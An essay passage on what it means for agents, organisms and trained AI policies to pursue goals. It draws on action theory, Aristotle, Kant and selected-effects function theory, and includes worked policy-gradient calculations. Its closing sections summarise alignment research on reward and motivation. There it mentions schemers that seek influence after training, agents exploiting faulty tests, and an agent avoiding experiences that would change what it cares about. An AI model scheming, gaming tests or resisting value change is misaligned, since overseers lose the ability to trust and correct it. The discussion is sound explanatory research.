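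A defender of Davidson could argue that success and failure may feel the same to the agent, so the explanation ought to be the same in both cases. This suggests that it lies in a mental state common to both. Thompson replies that wanting and intending are more like actions in progress than like beliefs. People believe *that* something is so, but they intend *to do* something, which cannot easily be restated as an attitude to a proposition. "I intend that I walk to school" suggests a habit. "I intend that I am walking to school" describes somebody who wants to be on the way but doesn't care about arriving. On Speaks's reading, "she wanted to cross", "she intended to cross" and "she was crossing" describe different stages of the same event.

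An action can even be in progress when nothing is happening. It can be true that a man is organising the peasants while he is taking a nap. Similarly, "she was going to bake a cake" can be true even if she never bakes one. Thompson imagines a society whose members at first explain actions only by other actions in progress. They later add "I am going to", and then verbs such as "want" and "intend" for actions they doubt anyone will finish. He takes this to support the view that explanations by actions are more basic than explanations by states of mind. Speaks leaves his students to decide whether it does. The story seems rather weak evidence, because people could have learned to talk about actions first even if desires had been causing those actions all along.

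It is harder to say what makes it true that an action is in progress. Some linguists count an incomplete crossing as a kind of crossing, while others appeal to how the event would have continued without interruption. The Second approach must explain what counts as an interruption or obstacle, which is where earlier attempts to define goals failed. Impossible ends are also a problem. Nobody was ever squaring the circle, so we have to say that people were trying to. "Trying" is also imperfective and can explain their pencil marks, but we still need to explain what made it an attempt at that particular result.

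Thompson's account also doesn't answer Davidson's challenge by itself. Al is mowing his lawn, and by doing so he is both keeping to his schedule and repaying his neighbour. Thompson needs some way to say that only one of these explains the mowing. Followers of Anscombe can appeal to Al's knowledge of what he is doing, which she thought people have without observing themselves. That helps if Al is honest with himself, but people can be wrong about whether they acted out of spite.

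### Explanation by the end itself

Teleological realists hold that an action can be explained by its end, and that such an explanation is true in its own right rather than an indirect report of causes. Charles Taylor defended such a view in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), arguing that goal-directed behaviour occurs because the goal requires it. Arthur Collins, George Wilson, Schueler and Scott Sehon later developed other versions.

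*Explaining Actions* (Grigore, 2022) examines Collins's version, which goes furthest in removing the agent's state of mind from the explanation. Collins agrees that people usually want the results they bring about, but he doesn't use this to explain what they do. For him, the outcome explains the action, provided that the agent was disposed to make up for at least some obstacles if the outcome had not occurred. His model is the control of body temperature. A helmsman similarly keeps a boat's heading steady as the wind and currents vary. In ordinary actions, the disposition shows when something goes wrong. If a light switch fails, for example, a person who wanted light will probably try another lamp.

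Grigore worries that a constant result can be a coincidence. A mathematical function may return the same value for every input without compensating for anything. Collins needs a condition that separates such cases from compensation, and Grigore finds it hard to state one that works for body temperature, steering and ordinary actions alike.

If the agent fails and the light never comes on, there is no outcome to cite, and only the agent's disposition to compensate supports the explanation. Collins's theory then depends on what the agent would have done, so it faces the problem raised by Ehring's bird, which would wound its prey whatever happened. Collins also removes the agent's desire from the explanation, which gives up the most obvious way to say that the bird meant to kill.

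Sehon avoids this by not defining ends in terms of outcomes or dispositions. For him, "she went to the café in order to meet her friends" states a basic kind of fact, which can be true even if she never met them and her desire did not cause the trip. He holds that observers discover such facts by asking which purposes make the best sense of the agent as a rational being. Löhrer adds that the best explanations of this type name the value the agent was trying to realise, such as friendship.

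Opponents of causalism reply to Davidson's challenge that Al mowed his lawn for convenience rather than revenge because he directed his mowing at convenience. If causalists may cite a causal fact to distinguish the two reasons, their opponents may cite a teleological one. Löhrer concludes that the debate is a stalemate, because neither side has independent evidence that its own kind of fact makes the explanation true.

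Löhrer also argues that Davidson fails his own test. Davidson thought that causation requires strict laws and that they can be stated only in purely physical terms. His theory therefore implies that some physical event corresponding to Al's reason caused the mowing, but it gives no way to tell which of Al's two reasons that was. A causalist can answer that the theory was meant to say what the difference between the two reasons consists in, not to diagnose individual cases.

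The teleologists' reply answers the challenge as stated, but it is less informative than Davidson's. If the desire for convenience caused Al to mow, then without that desire, and with everything else unchanged, he normally would not have mowed. The test is imperfect, because he might then have mowed out of the grudge instead. Still, the causal claim is about how Al works, and we could in principle check it. A teleologist can accept the same test as evidence, but then has to explain why a basic fact about the action's direction should vary so closely with its causes. In practice both sides would ask Al the same questions, such as whether he would have mowed if his neighbour had been away on holiday, and would disagree only about what his answers are evidence of.

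### Ends that can only be approached

The friends might have come to the café, and the woman might have reached the other side of the road. Other ends can never be achieved, but philosophers have long held that they can still explain what a thing does.

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle explains reproduction as the most natural act for a living thing, which produces another like itself so that it can take part in the eternal and divine as far as its nature allows. No perishable thing can last forever as the same individual, so it seeks that end in the only way it can, by leaving behind something of the same kind, as an oak leaves other oaks. Aristotle adds that "success is possible in varying degrees".

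Scholars dispute what the end is in Aristotle's example. Coates and Lennox (2020) argue in *Aristotle on the Unity of the Nutritive and Reproductive Functions* that feeding and reproducing both aim at preserving the living body, and thus the form, life and being of the individual organism. If preservation is the end, an organism achieves it every day it stays alive, so the example is a weaker model of ends that nothing can reach.

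The philosopher Gabriel Richardson Lear makes the unreachable end central to her interpretation of Aristotle. The usual distinction is between acting as a means to an end, such as buying flour to bake bread, and acting as part of an end, such as playing the first movement of a sonata. Lear adds approximation in a passage reproduced in *The Crux of Happy Lives* (2005). A thing can act for the sake of an end by being as much like it as a thing of its kind can be. The end then sets the standard of success, and the approximation gets its value from what it resembles.

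Two features of Aristotle's account of ends bear on goal attribution. First, *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* (Lear, 2004) explains that an end need not be something that anybody desires. Plants have ends, and an animal's end is what it is naturally for. Second, Aristotle mocked poets who wrote that a dead man had reached the end for which he was born, because an end is the best point, not just any last one. Unlike Flint's definition by convergence, Aristotle's therefore allows for a process that always settles in the wrong place.

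Aristotle's ethics seems to name contemplation as the highest good after devoting most of its pages to virtues such as courage. Lear resolves this puzzle by arguing that courageous action approximates contemplation, because both are exercises of reason that aim at truth. The review *Happy Lives and the Human Good* points out that, on her account, a soldier who dies bravely need not know that his action resembles contemplation, and only a philosopher would fully understand what makes it worthwhile. The review finds parts of the argument speculative, and Lear admits that Aristotle never explicitly says that practical reasoning is good because of its relation to contemplation.

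Whether or not this idea is a good reading of Aristotle, it needs more than resemblance, because any imperfect thing resembles many perfect ones. A wobbly hand-drawn circle is close to a true circle, but it may be even closer to some ellipse. Aristotle can say which ideal counts because he thinks each living thing has a nature that determines its end. Without such a nature, coming close to an ideal does not make behaviour an attempt to reach it.

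Immanuel Kant gave unreachable ends a different role, as standards by which people judge and improve themselves. His example in the *Critique of Pure Reason* is the wise man of the Stoics, a person of perfect wisdom who exists only in thought. No one can become such a person, and Kant thought it absurd even to portray one in a novel. But he did not consider the ideal a mere figment, because people compare themselves with it to measure "the degree and the defects of the incomplete".

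Ideals also guide enquiry. Kant calls an idea constitutive if it tells us what an object is like, and regulative if it only directs how we investigate. He compares a regulative idea to the point behind a mirror from which reflected rays appear to come. No light starts there, but tracing the rays back to that point makes their paths easier to understand. In his best example, astronomers first thought that the planets moved in circles. When they found that the planets did not, they kept the circle as a reference and treated the actual orbits as departures from it that followed a law. This led them to ellipses, then to the more elongated paths of comets, and finally to gravitation as the common cause. The circle helped astronomers explain the orbits even though no planet moved in a circle or had that as a goal.

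People who fall short of the ideal of the wise man use it to guide their own conduct, whereas astronomers used the circle as their ideal and it had no influence on the planets. Scientists can therefore explain a thing's behaviour by how it departs from a perfect case, even when the thing itself is not aiming at that case.

In *Regulative Ideals*, a chapter of *The Role of the Unrealisable*, Emmet (1994) focuses on how people use ideals in practice and sets aside whether the things those ideals describe exist. Her examples in the book include complete truth, absolute good and the general will, which is what a political community as a whole would want for its common good. Trying to get closer to these ideals influences what people do, and caring about them shapes what people criticise. Emmet warns against believing that people can fully realise them. Political idealists who believe this tend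 to become cynics when they are disappointed, which she considers an equal mistake.

### Pursuing what one believes impossible

Nicholas Rescher argued in *Ethical Idealism* (1987) that it can be rational to pursue a goal even if one knows that it is unattainable. McConnell's *Review of Ethical Idealism* (1989) sets out Rescher's two arguments for this claim.

It can be sensible to pursue an impossible goal for two reasons. First, pursuing it may be necessary for reaching other goals that are possible. A commander may set out to win a hopeless battle to impress his superiors, and engineers may make valuable discoveries while seeking a perfectly efficient engine. Second, aiming at perfection can produce better results than aiming lower. If a police chief can rid his force of 90 percent of its corruption only by trying to remove all of it, then it is sensible for him to try, even though he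 doesn't expect to succeed.

McConnell doubts that these people are pursuing what Rescher says they are, because it is hard to see how anyone can sincerely believe that a goal is unattainable and still regard themselves as pursuing it. If the commander thinks the battle is hopeless, surely he is only hoping to look as if he is trying to win. His real end is his superiors' good opinion, which he can get. Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he said that people can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but cannot choose them.

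Rescher answers that pursuing a goal with a minuscule chance of success is no different in practice from pursuing one with no chance. McConnell seems right to reject this for goals that one either reaches or misses. A one-in-a-million chance of winning gives the commander a small reason to fight for victory, which he loses if the chance is zero. If he fights just as hard after learning that the chance is zero, something else must be motivating him.

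The police chief is a stronger case because corruption comes in degrees. McConnell considers the response that the chief's real goal is the 90 percent reduction he expects. But a chief with that goal would stop when he reached it, while one who wants to abolish corruption would carry on. A sceptic could say instead that the chief wants as little corruption as possible, which he can achieve. This describes his conduct equally well and also treats zero corruption as the best case, so the only remaining disagreement is whether to call zero corruption his goal or the standard by which he judges his progress.

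Even getting "as close as possible" to a goal is sometimes unattainable. Dymetman's language models can always get closer to a perfect score, so there is no closest score for them to reach. Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, argues against the philosophers Larry Laudan and Robert Nozick that valuable but unattainable goals can be rational if people can approach them without a known limit. Agassi (1981), in *On pursuing the unattainable*, also rejects the view that it is never rational to attempt the impossible, though he adds that not every impossible aim is reasonable. His example is the unity of science, which is very worthwhile but quite possibly unattainable. The objection from belief is weak in such a case, because few people who work towards the goal are certain that it is out of reach.

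Both sides of this debate discuss agents that have opinions about their own chances of success. A system with no such opinions can't be insincere about pursuing an impossible end, so McConnell's objection does not apply to it. But it also lacks anything like the police chief's conviction that his force should be honest, which was the main reason for saying he was pursuing perfection.

### What a trained policy would need

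By Davidson's standard, the corridor agent would need one inner state that works like a desire for the coin and another that works like a belief that stepping right leads to it. Together, these states would have to cause its steps and continue to guide them. They would also have to concern the coin rather than the end of the corridor. The agent could meet this standard and still occasionally miss the coin. Its successes don't show that it meets the standard, because a network that favoured "right" just as strongly at every move, whatever was in front of it, would succeed as often without wanting or believing anything. Finding out whether the agent has the required states would involve looking inside the network or changing it, which is harder to do with Al.

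For Thompson, the agent's step to the right would have to be part of a larger action in progress. One can naturally say that the agent is stepping right because it is fetching the coin, and this could be true even in an episode where it never reaches the coin. But people also say that a river is cutting through a valley, so the grammar alone does not establish a purpose. Anscombe would also require the agent to know what it is doing, which the river does not.

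Pursuing the training objective is a poor candidate for an action in progress. Expected return is an average over episodes, so the agent is never halfway to a high average within a single episode. A tennis player can spend a season improving her average because she remembers her matches and changes how she plays. An agent with a fixed policy and no memory between episodes can't do this, and can at most be on its way to a goal within the episode, such as a coin.

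Collins would look for a disposition to compensate. The corridor agent's recoveries from wrong steps in five-move episodes don't establish one, because a policy that favours "right" equally in every cell would make the same moves without responding to the mistake. This is Grigore's problem of the constant function in a trained system. To show that it compensates, the agent would have to act differently when the situation calls for it, such as by turning back for a coin behind it. Sehon would ask whether the goal of collecting coins makes the best sense of the agent's behaviour as rational conduct, which it does not if the agent walks past a coin.

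Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, requires much less, because she traces the goals of AI systems to the people who design them. Her example is a program that monitors users' mental health and overestimates their risk of self-harm when the information is unclear. This caution makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and the program's workings alone do not explain it. Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility, and looking to the designers is sensible for that purpose. As an explanation of behaviour, her account has the weakness that Davidson identified. The corridor agent would have the goal of collecting coins even while it walked past one, because its makers wanted coins, but that goal would not explain where it was going.

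A policy approximates an ideal only if something connects it to that ideal in particular. A high score is not enough, because behaviour quite different from the best can score nearly as well. On Lear's reading of Aristotle, the nature of a living thing provides the connection, but engineers can later score the same policy parameters against another objective. One could reply that training makes a policy the kind of thing it is, just as a knife is for cutting because somebody made it for that. The objective would then be a proper standard for judging the policy, but it would not follow that the objective explains any particular step the agent takes.

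Kant's example of the wise man suggests a stricter condition for having an ideal, since people hold that ideal by comparing their conduct with it and reforming themselves. During training, the comparison takes place outside the policy, and afterwards a policy with fixed parameters may make no such comparison. The best possible policy is an ideal for engineers who measure how far the trained policy falls short of it, much as the circle was for astronomers. It would be an ideal for the trained policy only if that policy assessed its own behaviour against that standard and corrected it.

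## What the history of training explains

The coins a policy collected in training can explain why it steps right, even if it has no desire for a coin and no ideal of perfect play. Biologists explain body parts in much the same way. In a passage that Garson quotes in *Function and Teleology*, Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, said that a cat has sharp, curved claws for catching mice. He meant that cats have such claws because catching mice helped earlier cats to survive. This kind of historical explanation accounts for a present disposition by the past effects that caused some process to keep it.

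### Being there because of an effect

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise, so only the pumping is the heart's function.

Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's definition with the example of a leak in a laboratory hose. The leak persists because the escaping gas knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. Wright's definition makes knocking out scientists the leak's function, which seems absurd. Many philosophers responded by adding a requirement of selection. The selected-effects theory, which Garson considers probably the most widely held among philosophers, defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it.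 The leak has no function on this theory because it was not selected over other leaks that were worse at knocking people out. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends the theory as an analysis of the concept of function.

Philosophers who explain mental content by functions usually allow that processes similar to natural selection can also give rise to functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning from feedback is one such process. Natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, and learning changes the features of a single system, but in both cases features affect an environment, and feedback on those effects determines which features last.

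Elliott Sober pointed out in 1984 that selection preserves many features without favouring them for what they do. Hearts that pump also thump, so selection preserved thumping hearts, but it favoured them for pumping. In the corridor, training preserved a tendency to end up at the right-hand end, where the coin always was. But the reward depended on picking up the coin, so getting coins is arguably the function of the agent's steps. If so, an agent that walked away from a coin at the left-hand end would be failing to perform its function, even though it was behaving as it always had.

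The agent's steps may have functions other than getting coins. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, stresses that most biological traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next. Stepping right takes the agent to the end of the corridor, being there gets it the coin, and the coin gets it the reward. All of these effects helped to preserve the agent's disposition to step right, and a historical explanation can cite any of them.

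Functions can also change or lapse. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a rudimentary eye that cannot see, although its ancestors' eyes evolved for sight. *Dalechampia* plants probably first used resin to deter animals from eating them and later to reward pollinators. Some defenders of the selected-effects theory therefore count only recent selection. Systems trained in more than one phase raise the same question of which part of the history counts. If a language model learned a habit from text and kept it because later rewards favoured it, both phases are part of the habit's history, but only the second explains why the model kept it.

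### Functions that mostly go unperformed

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a version of this theory that accounts for failure. *Meaning Lecture 8*, a set of university notes on her work, gives the standard example of sperm, whose purpose is to fertilise an ovum, though very few do. The rare successes are enough for a historical theory to identify this purpose, because every animal that now produces sperm descends from sperm that fertilised an ovum. A theory that identifies a thing's goal with what it usually brings about would give the wrong answer.

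Male hoverflies provide a similar case for behaviour. They hover in one spot and dart after anything that moves like a female, including pebbles, distant birds and midges. The target is only very occasionally a female. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, explains that the fly turns according to a fixed rule about how the target's image moves across its retina. The mechanism spread because following the rule sometimes brought males and females together. Even in a male that only ever chased pebbles, the mechanism would still have the function of bringing him together with a female.

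Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, criticises theories that start from successful behaviour and then loosen their definitions to admit failures. Such theories need a threshold for how strong the tendency to succeed must be, and she argues that any threshold would be arbitrary. Her own theory needs no minimum success rate. It also applies clearly to Ehring's bird, which has the goal of killing but only ever wounds. If the bird inherited its way of striking from ancestors that survived by killing, then killing is the function of the strike, even if this bird never kills.

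But the theory does require some success. If an organism inherits or copies a trait, earlier instances of the trait must, in Millikan's words, "have actually performed F in the past", where F is the trait's function, and the present instance must exist because they did. A disposition therefore cannot have been selected for an effect that has never happened. If no ancestor of the bird ever killed anything, selection cannot have favoured the strike because it killed, though it may have favoured it because it wounded.

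This limits what a training objective can explain. Training can have selected the corridor agent's steps for getting the coin, because the agent has collected many coins, but not for achieving a perfect average, because its expected return has never been 1. Similarly, if a program has won games but never played perfectly, its training can explain its moves by the games it won, or by the fact that some moves led to more wins than others. Its training can't explain them by the best possible policy, because that policy never existed and so had no effects.

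Even if a policy's function is to perform perfectly, that function does not explain why the corridor agent steps right 97 times in 100, because perfect performance played no part in producing that figure. Millikan allows a product to take its function from whatever made it. A new can opener is for opening cans even if it is defective and never opens one. Someone could similarly argue that a training procedure is for finding the best policy, and that each policy it produces inherits the function of performing perfectly. This argument may supply a standard for calling a policy defective.

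### The smallest policy update

A simple example shows how past successes build a disposition. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. It chooses the better action with probability p. Its policy has a single adjustable number, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of choosing the better action. When θ is 0, p is 0.5, and as θ grows, p approaches 1.

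Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises expected return. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes θ after each attempt by the product of the step size α, the reward, and the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. For the better action, that rate is 1 − p, so θ rises by α(1 − p). After the other action, the reward is 0, so θ stays the same. Since the learner chooses the better action with probability p, the average change per attempt is αp(1 − p). The table leaves out α, which only sets the scale.

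| p | Attempts that use the better action | Push on θ after such an attempt, 1 − p | Average push, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 99 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |

The average update to the policy is small when the probability of the rewarded action is near 0 or 1. At 0.99, the learner gets the reward almost every time, but each reward hardly changes the policy because it already favours the action so strongly. At 0.001, a reward would change the policy a great deal, but the learner almost never takes the action that earns it.

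The same formula shows how the shortfall shrinks. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p rises on average by about αp²(1 − p)² per attempt. The best expected reward is 1 and the policy's is p, so the shortfall s is 1 − p. When p is close to 1, each attempt reduces s by about αs². After a large number of attempts t, s is therefore roughly 1/(αt). If α is 0.1 and p starts at 0.5, the shortfall reaches 0.01 after about 1,100 attempts, 0.001 after about 10,100 and 0.0001 after about 100,200. Each tenfold reduction takes around ten times as many attempts as the one before, and p never reaches 1.

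Getting started can be just as slow. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 10,100 attempts, the same as going from 0.5 to 0.999. These figures assume that every update equals the average, but real runs vary, especially when rewards are rare. If the learner never chooses the better action, every reward and update is 0, so θ never changes.

Tasks that need several correct steps make this problem much worse. Suppose the corridor agent has the same probability p of stepping right at each of its three moves. It gets the coin in a fraction p³ of its episodes, and each success raises the log-odds of stepping right by 3(1 − p) times α. The average push, again leaving out α, is therefore 3p³(1 − p). This is about 0.19 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.000003 when p is 0.01, because the agent then gets the coin only once in a million episodes. A reward for each step to the right would let training build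 on partial successes.

Millikan's requirement of past performance therefore has a close counterpart in this kind of training, but there are exceptions. If the two rewards are 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the average push is still αp(1 − p), but it now comes entirely from attempts at the worse action. Each penalty makes the better action slightly more probable, even if the learner has never tried it. The history still explains the change, but through the bad effects of the worse action.

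Supervised learning does not depend on the learner's own successes. If a teacher supplies the right answer and the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability p, each example raises θ by α(1 − p), whichever answer the learner would have chosen. When p is 0.001, this increase is a thousand times the average increase from reward. A network can therefore learn an answer it has never given, as language models do when they learn to predict the next word. The example and the process that produced it explain the new disposition.

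Most networks also use the same parameters in many situations, so a reward in one position can make a move more probable in a position the system has never met. Philosophers have raised a similar difficulty for the selected-effects theory, which seems unable to give a function to a trait that first appears during an individual's lifetime. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that the objection misunderstands Millikan's theory. In Millikan's example, a newly hatched chick has to learn which hen is its mother. No ancestor ever followed that particular hen, but following her has a function because it comes from a mechanism that evolved to make chicks follow their mothers. Similarly, a program's move in a new backgammon position can have the function of winning if it comes from a general disposition that won earlier games.

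### Learning as a structuring cause

When a room cools, a thermostat turns on the heating. The fall in temperature triggers this, but only because an electrician wired the thermostat to the heating. Fred Dretske called the fall in temperature a triggering cause and the electrician's wiring a structuring cause. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning is a structuring cause of what animals do. It connects an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates.

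Butlin sets out the theory with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when there are red pellets in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some, finds them good to eat, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske's account has three conditions:

- the internal state correlates with something in the environment, here red pellets;
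- the system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state;
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

If the state had not occurred when red pellets were present, pecking would not have brought food and the connection between the state and pecking would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets and that the bird's pecking is an action governed by thought. The bird may later peck at a red bead because the bead triggers the same state. Its training still explains the peck, which is a mistake because the bead is not a pellet.

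Learning therefore explains more of the bird's pecking than the bad night's sleep did of the sharp remark, since the bird's state causes pecking partly because of what that state indicates. But not every rewarded disposition meets the conditions. A corridor agent that favours "right" whatever is in front of it does not meet them, because its training recruited no state that detects a coin.

Butlin thinks the theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained on labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it presumably correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet thus meets all three conditions, but it seems odd to call it an agent. Its parts have functions, as a heart does, without the whole system pursuing a goal.

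DQN learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts this estimate towards R + γQ(s′, a′), where R is the immediate reward, γ the discount for delay, s′ the new state and a′ the action with the highest estimate there. This passes credit back from a reward to the moves that made it possible. For example, an agent might have to take three steps along a corridor to reach a reward of 1. If it keeps its estimates in a table, starts them all at 0, fully replaces the old estimate at each update and uses γ = 0.9, the first success gives the last step a value of 1. The second success gives the middle step 0.9, and the third gives the first step 0.81.

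AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would ignore such effects if there were any. Butlin therefore amends Dretske's account so that a system is an agent only if the process that shaped its outputs was sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning that it used information about how outputs affect later inputs and worked to increase reward over whole episodes. Such a system still qualifies after its training ends, because that process produced its behaviour. The two-action learner does not qualify, because its choices never change its situation. Neither does a language model trained only to predict text, although many chatbots have also had reinforcement learning.

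Suppose engineers record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and train a second network by supervised learning to do the same. Butlin holds that this mimic is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. The actions are in the training data because of their instrumental value, but the mimic's own training was not sensitive to that value.

Millikan's theory seems to imply something different about the mimic's functions. Its dispositions are copies of earlier ones that got coins, and if the engineers copied them because they got coins, getting coins may be their function too. History is still essential to function on both views. Millikan accepts that if scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a person, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood. She compares such a double to fool's gold, which has the marks people use to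 recognise gold but isn't gold.

Two networks with the same parameters would pass and fail the same tests, whatever their histories, so the history of an exact copy explains how its behaviour came about but doesn't help predict it. In practice, however, a mimic matches the agent it imitates only roughly, and mostly in situations like those in the recordings. Its history is then useful evidence about where the two will diverge.

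### Admission and teaching

Philosophers of biology have long disputed whether selection explains why an individual has its traits. Sober argued that it does not. He imagined a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entry test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. Explaining that requires looking at how the child learned. Similarly, he thought, natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population, while inheritance and development explain why an individual has it.

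Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. When a useful trait spreads, many more organisms have it, so a later mutation has more chances to improve on it. Selection therefore affects which new traits are likely to arise as well as which ones last. Millikan also thinks that selection helps to explain individuals. At least some ancestors survived or had offspring only because they had a trait that selection favoured, so that trait is among the causes of their descendants existing and having it. Genes and mutations are causes too, but, as she says, nothing has a single cause.

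A defender of Sober can accept all of this and reply that it explains why this animal exists, but not why it has sharp claws instead of lacking them. If its ancestors had died out, this animal would not have existed at all, with or without sharp claws.

The objection is much weaker when training modifies one network throughout. The network existed before its first reward, with different dispositions, and training changed them. Ordinary training is therefore more like teaching a child to read than like admitting only children who already can. If the coin had been at the left-hand end in every level, the same network would presumably have come to favour "left". So its rewards explain why it has this disposition instead of another, whereas Sober denied that selection could explain this about an individual.

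The sequence of updates explains why this file of parameters now produces steps to the right, even if one objects that a network with entirely different parameters is no longer the same network. A better reason for caution is that training may not count as "selection", since gradient descent does not keep a population of networks and discard the weaker ones. In reinforcement learning, alternative actions do compete, because raising the probability of one lowers that of the others. In supervised learning, training compares the network's output with an answer that somebody supplied. The historical explanation works in both cases, but only reinforcement learning closely resembles natural selection.

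### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward can explain how a policy came about without being what the policy aims at. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people who care about that above all. Selecting for X therefore does not always produce something that optimises for X, and an argument about trained agents cannot assume that it does.

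Turner argues that reward "chisels" patterns of computation into a network. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that result, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the agent has not been acting on thoughts about the button, the presses do not strengthen such thoughts. The agent may later learn that the button causes reinforcement and still not acquire a motive to press it. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward.

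Reward determined every change in the two-action learner's single parameter, θ, but θ only sets how often the learner takes each action. It cannot represent reward or anything else about the future. Training on reward therefore does not imply that the resulting agent aims at reward. A large network might still have such an aim, since it has ample room to represent its own training.

Theorists have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these proofs depend on conditions that do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that has never taken an addictive drug will not necessarily come to seek it, however rewarding it would be. The calculation for untried actions supports this point.

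In a note added in September 2023, Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions without learning a model of their consequences. The restriction matters because other systems use reward when choosing actions. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. R-Max, an algorithm Butlin describes, keeps one table of the states each action is likely to lead to and another of the rewards expected there. It uses them to work out the consequences of every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, and starts on the most rewarding one.

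R-Max clearly optimises for reward, as anyone can see from its procedure. More precisely, it optimises for the reward recorded in its table, which can be wrong and would keep guiding its choices after engineers stopped issuing rewards. Whether a planning system optimises for reward depends on the quantity it uses to plan. A system that scored outcomes by something else, such as how much trash was in the bin, would not be optimising for reward, even if rewards had shaped its scoring.

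In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection that also applies to policy-gradient methods. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour choosing actions this way over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is most plausible when reward always differs slightly from any other target. For example, if people rate an AI system's answers, it can almost always score a little higher by working out which answer they will rate most highly.

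Steve Byrnes replied that small differences in reward may not decide the outcome. Early in training, completing the task and getting reward usually go together, so an agent may come to want either or both. Other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. An agent that already cares about the task and understands its situation may also avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Christiano's argument depends on training long enough, and exploring widely enough, for small advantages to accumulate. Whether training does so is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between systems.

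Part of the disagreement is about words. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued that one can call reward an objective while accepting everything in Turner's essay about how reward works. As with Flint's example of gradient descent, the learning algorithm can have a target, here higher expected reward, that the policy it produces does not share. Turner still thinks that calling reward an objective misleads people, because it encourages them to assume that the agent shares that objective. Describing the algorithm's target and the policy's separately removes most of the ambiguity. "It was trained to maximise reward" is then true of the algorithm and leaves open what the policy does.

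### Selection and where training starts

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) tries to combine these positions. It treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the system does. A pattern has more influence if removing it would change the probabilities of actions by more and in more situations. Training increases a pattern's influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being reinforced. In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain outcome. This definition doesn't specify an internal mechanism, and one could describe any behaviour as a collection of narrow motivations.

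The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of what causes what, from the agent's actions through reward to a pattern's influence on the finished system. They then ask which motivations would do best at getting themselves reinforced, and find three broad classes that could all do equally well:

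- fitness-seekers aim at being selected or at something that closely causes it, such as reward;
- schemers have some long-term goal and seek influence after training as a means to it;
- "kludges" are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, that together earn the maximum reward.

Systems with different motivations would behave alike in training and could behave very differently afterwards, so knowing that training rewarded a behaviour is not enough to tell which kind of system it produced. The motivation that developers wanted may not be among those that training reinforces most, because a flawed reward sometimes favours disobeying instructions. For example, an agent that will not exploit a faulty test scores lower than one that will.

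The other half of Mallen and Shlegeris's model is what they call implicit priors, meaning everything besides selection that affects which motivations a system is likely to have. The most obvious is the text a language model learned from before anyone rewarded it. Training may also favour motivations that a network can represent simply, or ones that need little reasoning to act on. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was at the outset. The motivation that selection favours most is therefore not always the most likely one.

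The two-action learner illustrates how much the starting point matters. Suppose a policy follows one of two motivations in each episode, and the first earns 1.00 on average and the second 0.98. Each update raises the log-odds of the first by an average of αp(1 − p) times the difference in reward, 0.02. If the first motivation starts with a probability of 1 percent and α is 0.1, then 10,000 updates raise its probability to only about 1.2 percent, and it would take about 54,000 to reach one half. If training stopped before then, the policy would still follow the less rewarding motivation in most episodes.

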